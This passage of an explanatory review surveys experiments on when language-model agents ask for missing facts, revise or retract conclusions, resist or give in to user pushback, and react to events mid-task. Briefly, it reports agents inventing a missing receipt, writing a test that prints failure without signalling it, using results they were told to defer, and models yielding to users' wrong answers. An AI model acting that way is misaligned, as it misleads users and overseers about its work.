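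### Reading the signal from inside

A developer might not need to retrain a model if its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, already indicate that something is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for this indication with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one fact at a time, and labelled each of the 1,661 turns by whether the model had enough information yet. In about a fifth of the conversations as first generated, the user had given all the necessary facts before the last message, so that a turn's position alone would not reveal its label.

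A probe's score here is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random incomplete turn as more incomplete than a random complete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes trained on single questions with missing information did badly in conversations, typically indicating that the model had enough information one or two turns before it did. Probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91. The model's activations do contain information about whether it has seen enough, but the probes may be picking up little more than the user's wording.

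The researchers then used the probe to control the model. Whenever it put the probability that something was missing at 50 per cent or more, a program told the model to ask a question. In one conversation, Maria is baking muffins to raise money, and Qwen3.5-9B has to work out how much she makes:

| Latest fact from the user | Probe's estimate that something is missing | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
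| She made 6 trays | 99.5% | Asks how many muffins are on a tray |
| A tray holds 12 | 79.3% | Asks the price |
| Each muffin sells for $2 | 34.5% | Answers $144 |
| She donates a quarter before selling any | 40.3% | Answers $108 |

The third reply was correct given the facts the model had. It was premature because a relevant fact was still to come, but the model revised it as soon as that fact arrived. This was typical of conversations under the probe's control. Those with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, within four percentage points for each model.

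The next table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result. In the row for perfect labels, the program used labels that marked exactly when the model had enough information.

| When the model asks | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it chooses | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| At random moments, as often as with the probe | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
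| When the probe indicates a gap | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| When perfect labels indicate a gap | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Until the user has nothing to add | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| When it chooses, with all the user's messages repeated at the end | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe did almost as well as perfect labels, so a better detector would add little. For Qwen, even perfect labels did worse than leaving the model alone. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use clarifications. In most conversations controlled by the probe, the model asked at least one question that none of the user's remaining facts could answer.

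When instructions came in pieces, these four newer models, left alone, answered too early in at least 92 per cent of conversations, yet they often recovered. Repeating the user's messages at the end still improved their results by 5 to 23 points, so they were not using everything they had read. The damage was milder than Laban and colleagues measured, but the tasks were different and the conversations had only three to five scripted turns, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to better models.

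### How much is missing, and what to ask

Larger models have trouble with the questions themselves. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems where the number of missing facts is known. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that is either a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these questions would separate all four animals, so the problem has three missing facts, although asking about gills first is enough if the animal is a shark.

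In logic problems with missing facts, the models answered that nothing was missing only 0.6 per cent of the time. But when two or more facts were missing, they counted them correctly less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, their counts were too low more than four times as often as too high.

The models were worse at choosing what to ask. When two facts were missing, no model picked exactly the right facts to ask for in more than 40 per cent of problems, and with three missing, none exceeded 20 per cent. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. They solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing values, so their reasoning wasn't the main obstacle.

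A model can answer correctly by luck or from background knowledge, so Huang and colleagues scored whether it had gathered enough facts to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right. In an earlier medical test called MediQ, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 60 to 70 per cent of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. A developer who measured only correct answers would conclude that such a model can recognise when it has enough information.

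A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. In logic problems with at least two missing facts, models that asked a useless question first and a useful one second gathered enough information almost as often as models that started with a useful question. The more facts were missing, the more strongly success correlated with the number of questions a model asked. This fits the muffin experiment, where, of the timing strategies tested, asking until the user had nothing to add worked best for every model.

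After a useless first question, a model was more likely to recover if it had already mentioned the specific facts it needed in its reasoning. A general remark that information was missing made almost no difference. The order of questions can also matter. In problems based on clinical guidelines, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually got every fact. For example, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next.

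The likely failure for an office agent is therefore to ask one sensible question, get an answer and start work with two facts still missing. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may ask better questions.

### When a decision settles

A model's confidence changes as it reasons, even when it has all the information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measured this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small, fully visible grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a direction, which gave them a probability for each of the four moves.

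The model changed its preferred move six times on average, and typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. Its probability for the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Even when that probability was above 0.9, there was an 8.9 per cent chance that the model would switch again.

The 8.9 per cent figure is the chance of a later switch at moments when the model already favoured the move it finally made. After each of these switches the model came back to that move, so stopping early would have led to the same choice. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an agent acting at 0.9 makes the wrong move. An agent that is still reasoning can't know which move will be its last choice, so it would also act when it strongly favoured a move that it would later have dropped. With those moments included, the chance of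 a later switch is at least 8.9 per cent, and they are the moments when acting early changes the result.

High confidence was also easy to overturn. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.95 or more, the researchers changed its preference in 62.5 per cent of cases by inserting a sentence saying that its second choice was correct.

It might seem better to run the agent several times and check whether it behaves the same way. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B use a search tool to answer each of 100 questions ten times. For each question, they compared the model's internal activations at the fourth step across the ten runs and measured how much the total number of steps varied. Questions with more similar activations tended to vary less in the number of steps, with a correlation of −0.35.

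Much of this correlation came from runs that had found the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers controlled for it, the activations added almost nothing to the prediction. The correlation was −0.57 for easy questions and near zero for hard ones, where a warning would be most useful.

Similar activations also didn't mean that the agent was right. For 21 questions, most runs gave the same answer, and the scoring marked nearly all of them wrong. Average similarity was 0.93 for these questions and 0.90 for those the agent usually got right, a difference that could easily be chance. The scoring was strict, and the agent got 92 per cent right in a later test with more lenient scoring, so some of the 21 answers were probably correct but worded differently from the expected ones. In the later test,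 telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28 per cent less variable than adding filler text of the same length did, but no more accurate. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects whether an agent has settled, and that a separate check is needed to tell whether it is right.

### What "act when confident" would require

In the earlier calculation, a wrong action loses 100 and a delay loses 10, so the agent should act when its probability of being right is at least 0.9. This rule can fail if the agent is overconfident. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time when it reports 0.9, it will act with an expected loss of 20, when waiting would have lost only 10.

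A developer can correct for this by checking how often the agent was right at each level of confidence on past tasks, but the correction may not carry over to new tasks. Kamiński and colleagues used questions from other subjects to set a probe's threshold for classifying single questions as unanswerable, then applied it to mathematics problems and questions about a text. Half of each set was unanswerable, but for Qwen and Granite the threshold classified 94 to 99 per cent of the mathematics problems as unanswerable and none of the questions about a text. The probe usually ranked questions within a set better than chance, so the main problem was the threshold.

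The agent also needs to estimate the probability that no further fact would change its action. This differs from its confidence in an answer based on the facts it already has. A model can be almost certain that 72 muffins at $2 each bring in $144 when its input leaves out that Maria is giving some away. Repeating the run doesn't measure this probability, because the same fact is missing every time.

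For a draft or a calculation that only the agent has seen, the rule may be good enough, since the newer models usually revised their premature answers when they received the missing fact. Before making a payment or deleting something, the agent should list the facts that would change what it does, ask for each one it lacks, and then ask whether there is anything else. This takes the user a minute or two and doesn't require the model to estimate correctly how many facts are missing.

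## Do models correct their statements when the evidence turns against them?

In the muffin and snowball conversations, each late message added a fact. A late message can also retract one, as when a colleague admits that a figure in last week's email was wrong. A user may also object to an answer without saying why, or a model may write something that conflicts with what it would say if asked separately. The right response differs in each case, so it helps to define correct revision first.

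### What correct revision requires

The best-known formal account is AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, together with everything that follows from them. Contraction removes a belief without adding its opposite. Revision adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. A standard formula connects the two operations:

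K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here K is the set of beliefs, * is revision, ÷ is contraction, ¬p is the opposite of p, and + adds a sentence and its consequences. Suppose an agent believes that a shop is open. If it learns that the shop has closed, it should stop believing that the shop is open and then add the belief that it is closed. If it learns only that the web page with the opening hours is out of date, it should stop believing that the shop is open without adding that it is closed.

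AGM theory tells the agent to give up as little as possible, but it keeps no record of which beliefs support which. It therefore allows a conclusion to survive the loss of its only reason. The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 does keep this record. It stores each belief with one or more justifications, which are lists of the beliefs that support it. When a belief goes, the program works through the consequences:

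1. It marks every justification that used the belief as invalid.
2. It checks whether each affected conclusion has another valid justification. If so, the conclusion stays, and otherwise it goes too.
3. It repeats the check for anything that relied on the conclusions it has just removed.

A justification can also require that some other belief is absent. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) gives an example that shows why this is useful. An agent has to choose between candidates A, B and C. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. At first, B has priority.

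| What the agent learns | Correct choice if the scores are A 7, B 9, C 5 | Correct choice if the scores are A 9, B 7, C 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | B | B |
| The statement that B has priority is withdrawn | B | A |
| B is no longer a candidate | A | A |

With the first set of scores, the agent loses its original reason for choosing B but should keep that choice, because B's score becomes a valid reason once nobody has priority. An agent that assumes that losing this reason rules B out will switch to A, which is right with the second set of scores but wrong with the first.

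### Models seldom take back their own errors

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract wrong answers when nobody asks them to. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions that models often get wrong. One set asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, and the other gives a celebrity's parent and asks for the child. The test worked like this:

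1. The researchers collected the model's own answers. Asked for a politician born in New York City, for example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton".
2. In a separate conversation, they asked the model where Hillary Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if these replies contradicted the original question, so the model had the knowledge to reject it.
3. They put the question and the answer back into the model's context, as if it had just written the answer, and let it continue. A larger language model judged whether the continuation admitted the error.

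Retraction recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted. Precision is the share of its retractions that were of wrong answers.

| Model | Birthplace questions: recall | Precision | Celebrity questions: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90% | 14.8% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 99% | 1.5% | 88% |

The models failed to retract at least 74 per cent of their errors, even though they could recognise each one when asked about it separately. Their retractions were mostly justified, though Olmo2's figure of 88 per cent on the celebrity questions means little, because it made only 17 retractions and most of the answers in that set were wrong anyway. In the earlier example of provisional action, an agent had to catch at least 75 per cent of its mistakes if waiting was reliable, although that agent had a new message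 to alert it.

A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer might represent it as false but carry on regardless, or it might represent it as true at the moment of writing. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a probe on 2,400 general-knowledge and science questions to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether an answer was correct. They call the probe's output the model's momentary belief. When they applied the probe to the continuation test, it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Straight after writing a wrong answer, the model usually represented it as correct, which supports the second explanation.

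The researchers then changed this internal state to test whether it affected retractions. They computed a vector v by subtracting the average activations for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. At the last token of an answer, they added αv to the activations or subtracted it, where α sets the strength. Subtracting v made all three models retract more than 70 per cent of answers, and adding it reduced retractions to nearly zero.

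The 70 per cent includes correct answers, so this did not solve the problem. In one version of the test, with v subtracted, Llama retracted 97 per cent of its wrong answers, but only half of the answers it retracted were wrong. These figures and the size of the test set imply that it also retracted about 96 per cent of its correct answers.

Part of the problem was that the model stopped writing. On the birthplace questions, Llama ended its sentence immediately after the answer 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers added "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, its recall rose from 26 to 57 per cent. This did not help on the celebrity questions.

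Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama to say after each answer whether it was correct. Recall rose to 85 per cent on the birthplace questions and 90 per cent on the celebrity ones. The probe's output also matched the facts better, so the training had changed more than the model's wording. But the published figures imply that the share of correct answers Llama retracted also rose, from 3 to 24 per cent on the birthplace questions and from 4 to 10 per cent on the celebrity ones.

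These experiments used short factual answers. The main tests used small models, although the probe gave similar results on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Such models often break off and write that something is wrong, so their results could be quite different.

### Do reasoning models do better?

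The choice between waiting and acting provisionally turned on whether a model that has already committed itself is worse at seeing its mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this for statements. The experiment placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A simple example is the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. In the user's message, the model corrects it. In its own reply, it may let the claim stand and stop. The measure is:

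blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A blind spot of 0 per cent means that a model corrects its own errors as often as it corrects errors from others, and 100 per cent means that it never corrects its own. The average for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5 per cent. For reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative.

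Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Most examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of course. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example has 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89 per cent, and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples containing corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

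The researcher planted the errors in the main test. Models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of the mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, even when the mistake appeared in the user's message. A model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a wrong solution wherever it appears, so removing the blind spot would still leave many errors uncorrected.

Experiments on reasoning models show the same gap between planted and natural errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On school mathematics problems, the three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned to a wrong conclusion and then gave the correct final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it much more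 often, in 43 per cent of these problems and 82 per cent of a harder set.

A silent correction revises an earlier statement without retracting it. This does no harm if only the final answer matters, but a person or another agent who has read the reasoning may have picked up a wrong figure that is never marked as wrong.

The four models seldom recovered from errors that had not been planted. By Phan and colleagues' figures, when the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most 11 per cent of cases. An earlier experiment, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), also found that every model it tested had some ability to recover from planted errors, but all except R1 lost accuracy.

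*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after they first reached an answer to a mathematics problem. The models usually went on to check it, and more than 90 per cent of these checks left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many first answers were right and needed no correction, so this figure is not the share of errors that the models corrected. The checking used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

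Training models on examples with more checking raised their accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because their first answers were better. Correcting those answers afterwards contributed only 0.3 points. This is a reason for agents to do their thinking before they commit themselves. The models in these experiments date from 2025, but newer ones may check their work more effectively.

### When somebody else withdraws a reason

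Park and colleagues found that models often abandon their conclusions when somebody withdraws a piece of evidence, which is surprising if models rarely retract their own errors. They gave ten open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, a question and some evidence. After the model answered, they withdrew part of the evidence and asked again. The original answer was still correct in half the cases.

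In one of the four tasks, the models chose between three candidates. In another, they tracked where people were from reports of their movements. If one report puts Mary in the kitchen and the next puts her in the garden, withdrawing the second should change the answer to the kitchen, but withdrawing the first should change nothing. The other two tasks, FOLIO and ProofWriter, tested logic. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered immediately and when they first wrote a brief explanation.

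| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stand: immediate | With brief reasoning | Answer should change: immediate | With brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Movements | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The candidate task is the clearest case, because the models almost never got the first question wrong. More than half the time, they then abandoned a choice that was still correct. A model could achieve the much higher 93.1 per cent in the other condition by ruling out the original candidate and choosing the better of the other two. Some of the models' explanations show this mistake. In one case, a candidate who had lost priority still had the top score of 837, but Gemma3-27B chose someone else for having "the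 highest score at 774".

The pattern was reversed in the movement task, where models that answered immediately did worse when the answer should change. So they don't simply drop every conclusion that loses a piece of evidence.

Results also varied widely between models. On the candidate task, Qwen3-32B kept the correct choice 98 per cent of the time, Qwen3-14B 17 per cent, and the two OLMo models less than 1 per cent. Brief reasoning raised Qwen3-14B to 98 per cent but Mistral-7B only from 5 to 9 per cent. It made Gemma3-4B less likely to switch, but no better at identifying when it should. That model's accuracy rose from 62 to 98 per cent when the choice should stand and fell from 56 to 43 per cent when the choice should change.

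Instructions had little effect when the researchers tried several kinds on five of the models. The most useful kind told the model to judge from the remaining evidence and keep its earlier answer if that evidence still supported it. On average, this raised accuracy by 3.2 points when the answer should stand and 1.9 points when it should change.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained each of the five models on one task at a time, including both cases where the answer should stand and cases where it should change. Average accuracy on the task a model was trained on rose by 32 to 53 percentage points when the answer should stand and by 2 to 45 when it should change. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 17 to 99.8 per cent on the candidates whose selection should stand.

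Little of this carried over to other tasks. The next table shows the average change in percentage points after training on the candidate task alone.

| Task | Answer should stand | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | +5.8 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +2.0 | +2.6 |

On FOLIO, Gemma3-4B gained 23 points when the answer should stay the same but lost 12 when it should change, while Llama-3.1-8B scored lower in both cases. A model can learn the candidate task's simple rule without learning to look for other support in general. For example, an agent whose supplier withdraws a delivery estimate may have three other reasons to expect the parts on Friday, and skill at choosing candidates may not help it find those reasons.

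### When a user objects without giving a reason

A user who writes "Are you sure?" has not changed the evidence. The question is at most a weak sign of an error, and the model should check its answer without assuming that the user is right to doubt it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to please the user.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models with extended reasoning switched off. After the model answered a question, the user pushed a particular answer three times. If the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The models ended up accepting the wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about well-established facts. In logic puzzles, they accepted it 6.4 per cent of the time when a single clue ruled it out, and 48 per cent when ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues. On personal choices, which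 have no correct answer, they endorsed the user's preference in 77 per cent of conversations.

Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models adopting the user's answer when they couldn't reliably work out their own. A model gave in 3.5 per cent of the time on puzzles it usually solved and 35.5 per cent of the time on puzzles it usually failed.

More reasoning removed the problem in the two models the researchers retested. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never accepted a wrong answer in about 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations. The count excludes some of the largest problems, on which Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of space to reason.

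Reasoning has not always stopped models from giving in to false claims. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 did so in 18 per cent of trials. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that five multimodal models, which take images as well as text, gave in about half the time when the user repeatedly stated a wrong answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen model abandoned correct answers mostly in English, the language in which it was most competent, so ignorance does not always explain why models give in.

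All these experiments measure how often models accept a wrong suggestion. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score, even if it also rejected every valid correction. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. Small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then expressed doubt without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The model could write a reply of limited length before it answered again.

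| Model and test | Limit on the reply | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
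| OLMo-2-7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

With room to reason, the Qwen models corrected far more of their errors. The share of correct answers they abandoned changed much less. (The two smallest changes in accuracy, −1.3 and −1.2 points, could be chance.)

Whether an objection helps on balance depends on how good the first answers were. Let a be the share of first answers that were correct, k the share of correct answers the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then:

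change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the starting accuracy a was 0.66, so the change was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. The objection raises accuracy whenever a is less than c/(c + k), which here is 76 per cent. For OLMo on the science questions, the starting accuracy of 77 per cent was above the limit of 74, so the objection would slightly lower it.

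Asking a model to review its own work carries the same risk. In *MatSciBench*, a test of materials science (2025), five models without extended reasoning reviewed their answers and made 233 better and 342 worse. In about 70 per cent of the cases where a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, it had found an error that wasn't there.

### Can one training target fix both failures?

Models don't retract enough of their own errors. They also abandon too many sound conclusions when another party withdraws a reason. The table compares the main results.

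| Situation | Correct response | How often models failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just written something wrong, and nobody objects | Retract it | 74 to 98.5% |
| Another party withdraws a reason, but other evidence supports the answer | Keep the answer | 53% on the candidate task |
| A user doubts a correct answer without giving a reason | Keep the answer | 14% for Qwen3-4B with long replies |
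| A user doubts a wrong answer without giving a reason | Correct it | 57% for Qwen3-4B with long replies |

The tasks differ, so the percentages don't show which failure is worse, but a single model can fail in both ways. Llama-3.1-8B retracted only 15 to 26 per cent of its own errors in Yang and Jia's experiment. On the FOLIO logic problems, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 16 per cent after a premise that the conclusion didn't need was withdrawn.

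Training a model simply to retract more often would make it abandon more correct answers, and training it to stand firm would make it keep more wrong ones. In Lee's experiment on Qwen3-4B, one adjustment to the model's internal activations stopped it from abandoning any correct answers after an objection, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Accuracy did not change. Applying the adjustment only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have improved it by 6.9 points.

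The model in that experiment had to answer without reasoning. When models could write long replies, the internal signal that predicted corrections no longer helped to predict which correct answers they would abandon. This suggests that a model can learn to correct more errors without abandoning more correct answers.

A better target is whether the final answer is right given the evidence that still holds. It rewards a model for changing a wrong answer and for keeping a right one, so a model can't score well by always keeping its answers or always retracting them. Park and colleagues used this target, and on average their models improved in both conditions on the task used for training. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning also rewarded both responses, but Llama still retracted many more correct answers than before. A suitable target is therefore not enough, because the model also has to be able to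 tell which answers are right.

Training toward a single target could plausibly fix both failures, but training on a single kind of example probably won't. Skill at the candidate task hardly transferred to logic problems, even though they resemble it much more than spontaneous retraction does. None of these experiments trained a model on withdrawn evidence and then tested whether it admitted its own mistakes, or the reverse. Until someone shows such transfer, developers should train on all the situations in the table, including cases where the answer should stand and cases where it should change, and measure separately how often the model wrongly keeps an answer and how often it wrongly changes one.

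Developers can also reduce both failures without retraining the model. They can catch more of an agent's errors by giving its draft to a second copy of the model and presenting it as someone else's work, since models correct other people's errors more readily than their own. They can keep the agent from dropping sound conclusions by having it store the reasons for each one, as Doyle's program did. When a supplier withdraws a delivery estimate, the agent can then check what else supports the Friday date before telling anyone that the date has changed.

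## Do agents change course when new events arrive during a task?

An agent that stores the reasons for its conclusions can work out which conclusions are affected when a supplier withdraws an estimate, but only if it reads the supplier's message in time. Researchers usually test whether models revise an answer by showing them new information and asking again. On a long task, new information arrives while the agent is busy with something else, and nobody prompts it to reconsider.

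Suppose an agent has put a property viewing with the user's friend Kaida in the calendar for three o'clock, and Kaida then emails to suggest four. The agent may not notice the email, may read it but leave the appointment at three, or may add an appointment at four without deleting the one at three. Better alerts would help the agent notice the email, but they wouldn't help it remember to delete the old appointment.

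### A simulated phone that doesn't wait

Many tests of agents pause the environment while the model generates text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock running, so a message can arrive while the agent is still deciding what to do. Its agents work on simulated smartphones, with 101 tools for using 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and cabs.

People wrote the 800 scenarios, each with scheduled events and a list of the changes the agent should make. A program compares this list with the changes the agent made. The agent can read any amount of information, but it fails the scenario if it misses a change or makes a wrong one.

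*ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, gives this example:

1. The user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent sends her a chat message and reports that it has asked.
2. The user tells the agent to pass the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts looking for a reply in the chat app.
3. The mother replies by email instead. The platform adds a notification to the model's context before its next step.
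4. The agent stops searching the chats, opens the email, sends the password to the father and tells the user.

Developers can set which events the platform notifies the agent about. At the lowest setting, only the user's messages trigger a notification, so the agent would have to check the inbox unprompted. The main Gaia2 results use the middle setting, which sends notifications for emails, chat messages and calendar events.

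The scenarios fall into five groups. Adaptability scenarios require the agent to react to events such as Kaida's reply. Time scenarios require it to act by a deadline. In one example, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each model completed. Froger and colleagues tested the first four models. The last three results come from *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents for changing conditions.

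| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 96.2 | 46.9 | 55.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 92.8 | 40.6 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
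| GLM-5.1 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 1.2 |

The newer models have nearly mastered search, but they still fail more than 40% of the adaptability scenarios. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

Scores on the Time tasks haven't improved, and more reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by making it miss deadlines. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock during text generation, the score of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0 to 34.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Slowness therefore explains many of the failures, but not most. Some scenarios also require several actions at almost the same moment, and an agent that makes one tool call at a time can't do this.

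### Subagents that finish at different times

New events can also come from an agent's own subagents. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies a main agent that divides a job among subagents and keeps working while they run. In one example, subagent A reports that a program passes its tests, and subagent B then cleans up the code. A's report no longer applies to the current program, but the main agent gets no message about this. It should rerun the affected tests but keep the server that subagent C has set up.

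Each of the 200 tasks has one scored event. A controller holds back the relevant result until the main agent has normally done the work it bears on. A contract, hidden from the agent, lists what the agent must change, keep, avoid and check again, and what the outcome should be. The score is:

score = 100 × (P + Q)/2

P is the average score for the parts of the process that apply, and Q is the score for the outcome. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It got two of the three process parts right (P = 2/3) and reached the required outcome (Q = 1), so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2 = 83.3.

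The table gives the average over nine models and the best model's score for each kind of event.

| Event | Example | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authoritative result arrives late | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked the summary table | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| An outdated result arrives | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Results conflict | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a fault | 31.2 | 41.5 |
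| A report arrives twice | A completion message repeats after the agent has used the work | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| A partial result comes before the full one | Separate columns arrive before the merged spreadsheet | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| A subagent fails | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| A result widens the task | Music has to play across all slides, not just one | 57.5 | 69.4 |
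| A key result is delayed | A diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run | 60.7 | 85.9 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest, 19.2. The tasks were feasible, since recovery programs written for each event scored between 96 and 99. The very low scores for repeated reports and failed subagents suggest that agents disturb work they should leave alone. But an agent also scores zero if it ends the job before the result arrives, so the averages mix bad responses with early finishes.

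Agents do react to the results. For three models, Zeng and colleagues replaced the agent's response with a continuation that the same model had written without seeing the result. Those continuations scored 3.7 to 16.1, while the real responses scored 19.2 to 39.7.

The researchers also labelled 112 problems in 106 runs, most commonly unreliable checking. One agent, for example, wrote a test that printed a failure message but didn't signal a failure. Other agents invented a missing receipt, used a result they were supposed to defer, or accepted plans that were each acceptable but together exceeded the budget.

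Telling three of the models to rebuild the rest of their plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5 to 10.2 per cent more model calls. The researchers didn't report whether the agents followed this instruction.

The main agent did slightly better when it received all the results together at the end, completing 29.7 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 26.0 per cent when the results arrived one by one. All nine models did better with the single batch, by 1.0 to 6.0 points. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held one of the required sets of plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. These results give some support for waiting, although the success rates don't count the time a user might save by not waiting.

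### New information in the middle of reasoning

New information can also arrive while a model is still reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing mathematics and programming problems while open models were working on them. In one problem, 12 students from each of four school years try an escape room in groups of six, with 45 minutes per group, for a total of 360 minutes. An update then reduces the number of students to ten per year and lets eight go in at once, which brings the total down to 225 minutes.

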